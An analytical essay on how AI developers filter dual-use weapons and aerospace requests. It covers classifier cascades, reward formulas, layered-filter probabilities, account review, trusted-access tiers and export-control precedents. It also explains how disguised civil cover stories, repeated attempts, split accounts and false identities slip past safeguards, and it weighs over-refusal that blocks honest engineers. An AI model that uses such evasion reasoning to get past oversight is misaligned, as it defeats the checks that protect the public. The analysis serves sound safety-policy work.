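Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a set of rules. This method works best when the prohibited subject is small and distinctive. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says such filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons block a narrow category of content, but warns users that they sometimes block legitimate requests.

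A rule against weapons guidance software is harder to turn into examples. The language model can easily write requests that mention a missile, and the classifier will learn to block those. The language model can also write disguised requests and mark them as prohibited, but a well-disguised request has the same wording as an honest civil request marked as allowed in the training data. Suppose one in a hundred examples with a certain wording is prohibited. A well-trained classifier will give that wording a score of about 1%, far too low to block. The developer can add more disguised examples until the score is high enough to block, but the classifier will then also block honest engineers who use that wording.

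Computing cost creates another weakness. Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so newer systems send it only what a cheap first check finds suspicious. Anthropic also uses this two-stage design for cybersecurity in Opus 5, according to NeuralTrust, an AI security company. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

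Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first check takes 1% as much computation as writing the answer, and the second, a larger classifier, takes 50%. If the first check sends 2% of exchanges to the second, the average is 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or 2%. Running the larger classifier on every exchange would take 50%.

The saving is large, but the second classifier only checks requests that the first one flags. If the first flags 60% of disguised requests and the second blocks 90% of those, the system blocks 54%. Even a perfect second classifier couldn't raise that above 60%. A first classifier that uses little compute is most likely to miss requests that change the stated purpose and use ordinary language.

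The two-stage system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic didn't cover conventional weapons, so that figure isn't an estimate of how many aerospace engineers a weapons classifier would block.

### Training that judges the answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced in August 2025, sets the reward for each answer to its helpfulness times its safety. If the model's response depends only on what an answer would let someone do, a user gains nothing by lying about their purpose.

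The formula shows when the model will hold back. Let h₁ and s₁ be the helpfulness and safety scores of a full answer, and h₂ the helpfulness of a limited answer that is completely safe. The model earns more by giving the limited answer when

h₂ > h₁ × s₁, or s₁ < h₂ / h₁

Suppose, using invented scores, that a general explanation of a chemical process is 70% as useful as the full procedure. The model then scores higher by holding back whenever the full procedure's safety score is below 0.7. Half-finished flight software is much less useful to an engineer. If it is only 20% as useful as the finished code, the model learns to hold back only when the finished code's safety score is below 0.2. A grader who reads a sensible request from a civil engineer will probably score the code much higher than that.

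OpenAI could tell graders to score GNC code more strictly whatever the user says it is for. That would be fairer to users whose wording happens to look suspicious, but it would not reduce the burden on the field as a whole.

### Answers that stop short of integration

A model can also explain how something works while withholding the detail needed to combine the parts into a working system. The sceptics say that most of the difficulty is in integration, which is a good reason to draw the line there. The Yemen cell's work supports this. According to Anthropic, its members used Claude to fit existing open-source software to their own flight computer, adjust it and test it in simulation. General explanations would have left them with much more to do.

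Integration is also much of what engineers pay for. A student can find the general principles in a textbook, but a small drone company uses a coding model to make its own software work on its own hardware. Without that help, the model would lose most of its value to the company. An attacker could also ask about one small fault at a time, and programmers routinely ask why two parts of a program conflict.

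OpenAI advises users of its cybersecurity and biology tools whose work is blocked by a check to concentrate on a defensive or preventive result and leave out details they don't need for it. It adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. The advice is reasonable for honest users, but those who follow it may send requests very similar to those of attackers who disguise their purpose, so the filter has to rely on how much detail they ask for.

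Anthropic also has an option between a full answer and a refusal. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers detect a relevant request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. If the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a somewhat worse answer but can keep working.

The drone simulations suggest that sending suspicious requests to a weaker model could be useful in aerospace. Sonnet 5 did far worse than Opus 5 against a moving vehicle, so switching to a model like Sonnet 5 would have withheld a lot of dangerous ability. Honest engineers whose requests were flagged would also get worse code, though it would probably still be good enough for simple tasks. Switching models would stop helping once the weaker model could also do the dangerous work, and it doesn't help when the classifier misses the disguise.

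### What recent tests measure

A model can refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more legitimate ones. Anthropic (2026) tested its small model Haiku 5.5 on 61 coding requests that break its cybersecurity rules and 61 that are sensitive but permitted, running each ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, while the older Haiku 4.5 had refused 66.6% and helped with 88.7%.

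This is good evidence for improving a filter before concluding that it has reached its limit. But the test used requests that Anthropic could sort into permitted and prohibited, and a filter can't be improved in the same way where a disguised request matches a civil one.

The results also support adding safeguards beyond trained refusal. Without them, Anthropic's larger models refused between 81.0% (Opus 5.5) and 88.5% (Mythos 5.1) of the same prohibited requests. More than a tenth got through, even though nobody had designed them to look harmless. A classifier that catches some of these is useful even if it never catches a well-disguised request.

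An aerospace developer would want to see a similar but larger test with permitted questions about rendezvous, landing and capture. Sixty-one requests cover only a small part of a field, and running each one ten times reveals little about the requests left out. If a filter blocked none of 300 different, randomly chosen permitted requests, one could be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below 1%. The same confidence in a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 requests, again with none blocked. Collecting that many questions from working engineers would take a lot of work, but a company that wants to advertise a low rate has ample resources to do it.

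### What extra layers add

Developers usually answer doubts about any one filter by pointing to the others. If three filters each miss 20% of disguised requests and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss together in only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8% of cases. Layering would then turn three mediocre filters into a very good system.

The mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated here, because an input classifier, a trained refusal and an output classifier all work from the same false story. Suppose that 15% of disguised requests are good enough to fool all three, and that mistakes on the other 85% are unrelated. For each filter to miss 20% overall, it must miss about 5.9% of that other group. The share that gets past all three is then

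0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15

The system misses about 15%, hardly better than the 20% that a single filter misses. A fourth layer of the same kind would make almost no difference.

False positives can still add up. If each of the three filters wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, and they block different ones, together they block about 3%. If the filters all miss the same weapons requests, the extra layers lose most of their benefit but may still block just as many honest requests.

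Layers help more when they use different evidence, and account review is the clearest example. In the Chinese targeting software case, Anthropic linked the user to military research institutions by combining account data with content that its safeguards had flagged. The filter hadn't stopped the software from being written, but it still helped by flagging some of the conversations that investigators needed.

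### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A filter that stops 95% of attempts therefore fails against 15 attempts about 54% of the time.

Recent models have improved a lot on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads. The security company Gray Swan built the test with the British and American government institutes for AI safety testing. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, and was 1.0% for Opus 5.5.

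Prompt injection is easier to stop than disguise in one respect, because a model can learn to distrust any instruction that arrives in a web page but can't distrust every instruction from its own user. The low rates for prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist 15 different civilian cover stories for the same weapon.

The 7.1% result for Haiku 5.5 is also an average of very different rates. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 0.2% of coding cases but in 24.4% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen, so the average understates the risk from someone who can choose where to attack.

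Making attackers try again still has some value, because every blocked attempt leaves a record. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers for a weapons project and the filter blocks each attempt with probability 20%. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get all 20, after about five blocked attempts. If each block has a 10% chance of leading to a review of the account, the attacker has about a 39% chance of being reviewed before getting the last answer. An honest engineer whose requests each have a 1% chance of being blocked would have about a 2% chance of being reviewed while getting 20 answers.

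These numbers are invented and assume that staff can review one block in ten. With a great many honest users, most of those reviews would find nothing wrong. Anthropic's policy allows for this, stating that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. Using several accounts would reduce an attacker's risk of being caught, unless Anthropic can link them.

### What a block costs an engineer

A weapons classifier is most likely to block legitimate work by people whose civil projects most resemble weapons, such as university rocketry clubs, launch vehicle developers, and drone firms that write their own flight software. When a model refuses, a large launch company can probably give the job to an experienced engineer, but a student club may have nobody else to ask.

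Anthropic's policy doesn't exclude any industry, so a defence contractor can use Claude for accounts or maintenance schedules, but asking for help with a missile breaks the rules even if the contractor is honest about it. Anthropic may agree different terms with certain government customers, but those terms don't necessarily cover the customers' suppliers. A filter that relies on stated purpose gives contractors a reason to say less about their work, which makes honest and dishonest requests harder to tell apart.

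The clearest complaints about over-refusal come from programmers and security researchers. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of false positives that users blamed on an updated classifier. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, a reply mentions someone whose game seems to have triggered a safeguard because its code used words such as "explode" and "destroy". Aerospace engineers also use many alarming words for ordinary things, so similar mistakes are plausible in their work, but these reports don't show how often they happen.

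A block can also disrupt the rest of a conversation. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), security researchers found that even a simple follow-up could fail once a conversation contained material Claude judged to be prohibited, and they had to start the session again. yurukusa, in *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, describes a wave of blocks in June 2026 in which a single false positive made every later message fail, including "hi". That is one user's unofficial account, and a software fault could explain it as well as a strict filter could.

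The cost is highest in long coding tasks, where a model may exchange hundreds of messages with a user and its tools. If each exchange has a small, independent chance f of a false positive, the chance of at least one in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a filter blocks 0.05% of exchanges, a project of 200 exchanges has a 9.5% chance of being blocked at least once, and at 1% the chance rises to 87%. Reporting the share of all traffic blocked may therefore give a much more favourable picture than reporting the share of projects interrupted. Real blocks tend to cluster in certain projects, so fewer projects would be interrupted than this calculation suggests, but those projects would be interrupted repeatedly.

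A company-wide average can also hide a high false-positive rate in one small field, so developers would have to publish rates by field for anyone to notice.

### When the trade is worth making

In the invented example from the statistical argument, the filter wrongly blocked about 111 honest requests for each hostile one it stopped. The filter is worth having if stopping one hostile request prevents more harm than 111 wrong blocks cause. If three-quarters of the blocked attackers get the same help by trying again or using another model, the filter wrongly blocks about 444 honest requests for each attacker it keeps from getting that help.

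For nerve agents, almost anyone would accept 444 wrong blocks to stop one serious attempt. That tradeoff is less obviously acceptable for questions about a drone's flight control, because the possible harm is smaller, an attacker still has to build and test the drone, and each of the 444 engineers wrongly blocked may lose an afternoon's work. A developer can reasonably use strict filters for nerve agents and light ones for drone flight control.

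Anthropic already varies its filters in roughly this way, giving less capable models lighter safeguards. For cybersecurity, it matched Sonnet 5's safeguards to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable than Mythos 5. For the more capable Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses. In biology, it gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, although these also limit research that could do good.

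Anthropic's changes to its cybersecurity filters are also evidence that it revises filters as promised. With Opus 5, it began to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it continued to block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic also tells users which security tasks are open to everyone and which its classifiers may interrupt, so honest researchers can plan around the limits.

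That change worked because people who defend a program usually have its source code, so the filter could use source code as a partial sign of who was asking. Aerospace has no equally good sign. An engineer could supply flight records from a real vehicle, but the Yemen cell had a real vehicle too.

An aerospace filter would probably work best against requests for a complete system and requests to select people or vehicles for attack, because few honest engineers make either. Blocking them would stop careless attackers and anyone who needs the model to integrate the components. The filter would have to allow most requests for individual components, so a skilled attacker could still collect those one at a time. A stricter filter on components would mostly affect engineers who, unlike security and life-science researchers, have no verification programme named in Anthropic's policy.

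## The view that access should depend on the user

An honest engineer and a weapons builder can send a model the same text, so people who want access to depend on the user conclude that a developer needs other evidence, such as the user's identity, employer and account history. A safeguard that uses this evidence can outperform the best one that uses only the text, because two users who send the same request may have very different records.

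OpenAI already takes this position on cybersecurity. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, the company wants a user's access to depend on who they are, how they use the model and any other evidence that they can be trusted. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology after investigating how researchers had used its models.

### What Anthropic concluded from its biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases. The first is the blocked grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. In the second, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. The classifiers worked as designed in both cases.

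In the other three cases, Claude gave substantial help. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project was meant to identify genes that shut down an immune defence, which is useful for both weakening and strengthening a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to either new medicines or poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of that work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from obtaining known biological weapons.

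Anthropic concluded that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use fields, where nobody can reliably identify a user's intent. It thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, with classifiers still in place for the most dangerous content.

The cases support the criticism of classifiers more strongly than they support basing access on the user. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm, so a check on whether a user was a real scientist would probably have let them in. Anthropic was more worried about institutions and countries, and in the first case it became more suspicious because a military institute was going to do the research. A trusted-access programme would therefore have had to decide which institutions to trust, which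 is hard to do without excluding a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic drew this conclusion about biology, so applying it to aerospace is an inference. Both fields are dual-use, but a restriction that makes sense for virus research could be excessive for drone flight control, where the possible harm is smaller and far more people probably have a legitimate reason to ask.

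### Evidence from a whole account

A developer can use some evidence about users without asking them to apply for access. Account-level review, for example, looks across the sessions on one account for patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning sign appears in 40% of hostile sessions and 10% of legitimate ones. The sign might be a question that doesn't fit the project the user described. A developer who flagged every session with the sign would catch 40% of hostile sessions and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. The developer could instead flag any account that shows the sign at least twice in five sessions. If p is the chance of the sign in one session and the sessions are independent, then

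share of accounts flagged = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that the sign never appears and that it appears exactly once. The rule flags 66% of hostile accounts and 8% of legitimate ones, so the gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 58. With 20 sessions and a threshold of five, it would flag 95% of hostile accounts and 4% of legitimate ones.

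Most flags would still be wrong if hostile accounts were rare. If one account in 10,000 were hostile, the five-session rule would flag about 1,200 legitimate accounts for each hostile one. That is far too many to justify closing accounts automatically, but a flag could be a good reason to look more closely at the account or ask the user for identification.

The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, and an engineer's sessions usually aren't. Someone who works on capturing dead satellites may show the warning sign every time, while someone who designs weather balloons never does. Suppose 10% of legitimate users and 40% of hostile ones always show it, and the rest never do. The rule then flags the same 10% and 40% that a single session would, however many sessions it uses.

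New accounts cause a different problem, because the developer sees only part of each user's record. If a hostile user's five sessions are split two, two and one across three accounts, the chance that the rule flags any of the accounts falls from 66% to 29%. An account review can more easily piece together the Yemen cell's divided work if all the sessions stay on one account. Bans don't necessarily keep a user out. After Anthropic closed the accounts connected to its first biology case, the operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks.

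Resellers create the opposite problem by putting many people's work on one account. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In the invented example, if one of 12 equally active customers were hostile, the sign would appear in 12.5% of the account's sessions, compared with 10% for an honest user. A developer with that many sessions could measure the rate quite precisely, but the difference would still be small.

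Sometimes a developer has no record to review because it has agreed not to keep a customer's conversations. Many businesses want this arrangement, called zero data retention, for good reasons, but the platform in the first biology case used it to hide what its users were asking. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that customer data be kept for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said this requirement had real drawbacks with customers but allowed it to study jailbreaks and limit the damage.

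Account details can supply evidence independent of the conversations. The reseller's account used a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies (intermediary servers) that a banned group of accounts had also used. But these details mainly show that someone is hiding their location. Anthropic closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional restrictions, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

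### Trusted access in cybersecurity

Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that find and fix a flaw can also help someone exploit it. Approved users get weaker blocks on the same models. There are now three tiers:

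| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

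Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals who apply to have government photo identification, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an organisation must supply evidence of its work, such as professional accreditation or a redacted test report. It must also attest that it does background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the American government.

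Some restrictions remain after approval. All tiers prohibit extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data. A security firm also needs separate approval to use its access to serve customers. Without this rule, a vetted company could resell its access to people nobody had checked.

Anthropic tested the tiers with ten challenges that required a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages, giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports these results:

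| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No verification | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A developer can give the same model very different limits for different users. Defense Access still blocked most trials, which is reasonable because that tier is for defensive work and the challenges involved attacking. The test measured how the safeguards behave once Anthropic has assigned a tier, but not whether the application process admits the right people, which is much harder to find out.

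Trusted access also means that strict default filters block less legitimate work, since many honest specialists can get permission to bypass them. Participants in Project Glasswing, an earlier programme that Anthropic has merged into this one, used its Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. They might have found some of these with weaker models, but the figure suggests that blocking everyone would have prevented a lot of useful security work.

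OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who do more to prove they are defenders. It has grown from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief. Members of the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions that OpenAI trained further for defensive work.

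### Biology, and the gap in aerospace

Trusted access is much less developed in biology. Anthropic distributes the same model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers who need fewer biology restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it is developing with the American government. The company has published far less about who qualifies for access in biology than in cybersecurity.

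Neither company is known to run a comparable programme for aerospace. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules mention flight operating systems, but only as critical systems whose defences an approved team might test. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a rocket engineer with Red Team Access would still face the same weapons classifier as everyone else.

An aerospace access programme could probably borrow a lot from the cybersecurity one. A lower tier might open detailed work on guidance software to verified companies and university teams, while a higher tier covered complete systems that have few civil users. Launch licences, flight permits and published research could help confirm that a project exists. In cybersecurity, a penetration tester can also show that a system's owner has authorised an attack on it. An equivalent check would be hard to create for aerospace, because a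 drone's owner can authorise any software for it, including software for a weapon.

### How export control handles the same overlap

Governments faced this problem decades before chatbots existed, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. The MTCR describes the technology in space launchers and ballistic missiles as "virtually identical". It is an informal understanding, not a treaty, and each member carries out the shared guidelines through its own laws.

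Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers complete rockets, including both ballistic missiles and space launchers, and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. It also covers major subsystems such as guidance sets. Members have a strong presumption against exporting any of these, whatever the buyer's purpose. Category II covers less sensitive items, including many components with other uses, and members have more discretion over each case. Since 2003, members have also had to control unlisted items that may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

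This resembles a filter that is strict about complete systems and more lenient about components. But officials reviewing a component also look at who wants it and why. They have reason to be careful even when the buyer is a space company. *NewSpace and the commercialization of the space industry* (2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned that a state could use commercial space activities to camouflage a ballistic missile programme. It added that many of the small launchers then in development may resemble missiles more closely than older launchers did.

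American export controls depend partly on how an item will be used. Section 744.3 of the Export Administration Regulations, published in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that an item will be used for a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries. They also need a licence if they know it will be used for a rocket or drone of any range that is meant to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, with a narrow exception for some allied governments' nuclear programmes. The term "rocket systems" explicitly includes space launchers, so a sincere civil purpose doesn't exempt the exporter.

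Exporters also need a licence if they know that an item is for a rocket or drone in one of the listed countries but can't determine the vehicle's range or whether it will deliver such weapons. Officials then consider the end use, how much the item would contribute, the recipient country's record and any assurances it has given. They refuse the licence if they think the export would contribute materially to missile proliferation.

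### What carries over to a chatbot

The uncertainty clause is probably the most useful precedent. When a classifier can't determine the purpose of an advanced guidance request, the developer could ask the user for evidence about the project instead of simply answering or refusing, at least for the few requests where a mistake would be serious.

Export regulators also consider substitutes. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its rules for some civil drones that can fly for less than an hour, partly because buyers could easily get them from other countries (*Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*). By the same logic, a developer could drop its identity checks for a task once open-weight models do it equally well.

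The licensing procedure itself is hard to apply to AI models. An exporter usually knows the buyer and what the contract is for, and can wait for an official decision. BIS's *Missile technology FAQs* warns that applications that need a certification about China's missile and launch capabilities can take several months. A programmer using an AI model may send hundreds of messages in a day and expects each answer within seconds. An AI developer can check a user or a project in advance, but it can't license each answer.

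Section 744.3 mainly covers long-range systems and the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, so a short-range drone with a conventional explosive would often fall outside it. Yet software written by a model may matter most for small drones, because their hardware is easy to buy.

Using a model over the internet hasn't traditionally counted as an export, either. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside its rules as long as the provider didn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a departure from this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign employees working in the United States.

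Anthropic could not exclude only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company understood that the order followed a report of a jailbreak. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which the program's defenders would also ordinarily ask. Two weeks later, the government exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

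The episode is a poor model for aerospace because a user's nationality is weak evidence of what they are building, and Anthropic had no quick way to verify it. More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter against the order, citing international competition and the need to repair vulnerable networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*). OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Both companies were already running trusted-access programmes, so neither was objecting to trusted access in general.

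### Privacy and exclusion

Trusted access requires people who have done nothing wrong to give up some privacy. An engineer may have to provide a passport and a selfie, then let the AI developer keep conversations that contain unpublished designs. Those designs may be a small rocket company's most valuable property. Anthropic's partial answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due later in the autumn of 2026. It will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control while Anthropic continues to guard against misuse. Individuals and small firms may not be eligible, and companies that are will still need identity checks.

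Students and new companies often lack the records that a developer wants to see. In the cybersecurity programme, a small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A similar rule in aerospace would exclude a drone company in its first year, when it might most need help with software. Amateur rocket builders may have no organisation to apply through.

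One reply is that established people could vouch for others. Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists lets a verified laboratory head add the laboratory's researchers. The plan doesn't loosen any safeguards, but a professor could take responsibility for a university rocketry club in much the same way. This wouldn't help researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, or people in supported countries whose employers are unfamiliar to a reviewer in California.

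Exclusion can also make things worse for honest users who stay outside the programme. Suppose that 10,000 honest engineers and ten hostile users want help with guidance software, and that 6,000 of the engineers and one hostile user pass verification. The share of hostile users, about 1 in 1,000 overall, is then about 1 in 6,000 among verified users and 1 in 450 among everyone else. This gives the developer a reason to make the default filter stricter, even though the 4,000 engineers still subject to it have done nothing wrong.

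Better filters can reduce the number of people who need to apply for access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's testing, an update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The users who gained most were people with everyday questions about health and education, for whom applying would have made no sense. An equivalent aerospace policy would leave textbook questions and routine debugging open to everyone and ask for verification only when a user wants unusually complete or sensitive work.

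### False identities and insiders

Attackers can lie to a verification team as well as to a model. Anthropic reports that proxy services create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly switched to another group when Anthropic banned those accounts.

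Most of those accounts had to pass much weaker checks than a trusted-access programme applies. Requiring physical identity documents and live selfies makes it more expensive to fake thousands of identities, and access keys that expire within seven days limit how long a stolen key is useful. Anthropic has found no attempts to copy the abilities of Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview by collecting their answers on a large scale, although seven Chinese laboratories have tried this with its public models. Restricted access may be the reason. But a weapons project might need only a few dozen good answers, far fewer than copying a model requires, so a single false identity could be enough.

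Insiders are harder to stop because everything they say about themselves may be true. The Russian freelancers who built software for attack drones, for example, were civil programmers. A verified employee could also use an employer's access for a private project. Limits on the number of users, background checks and retained conversations make this riskier for the employee, and work best when the employer would object to the project.

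Sometimes the employer wouldn't object to weapons work, as in SIPRI's scenario of a state that hides a missile programme inside its commercial space industry. A company in that scenario would be properly registered, employ engineers and launch real satellites, so it would pass most checks that an AI developer could make. Export officials can weigh the recipient country's missile programmes and proliferation record, sometimes with the help of intelligence. An AI developer mostly lacks that information, so it would probably need a government's help to decide whom to trust with access for the most sensitive aerospace work.
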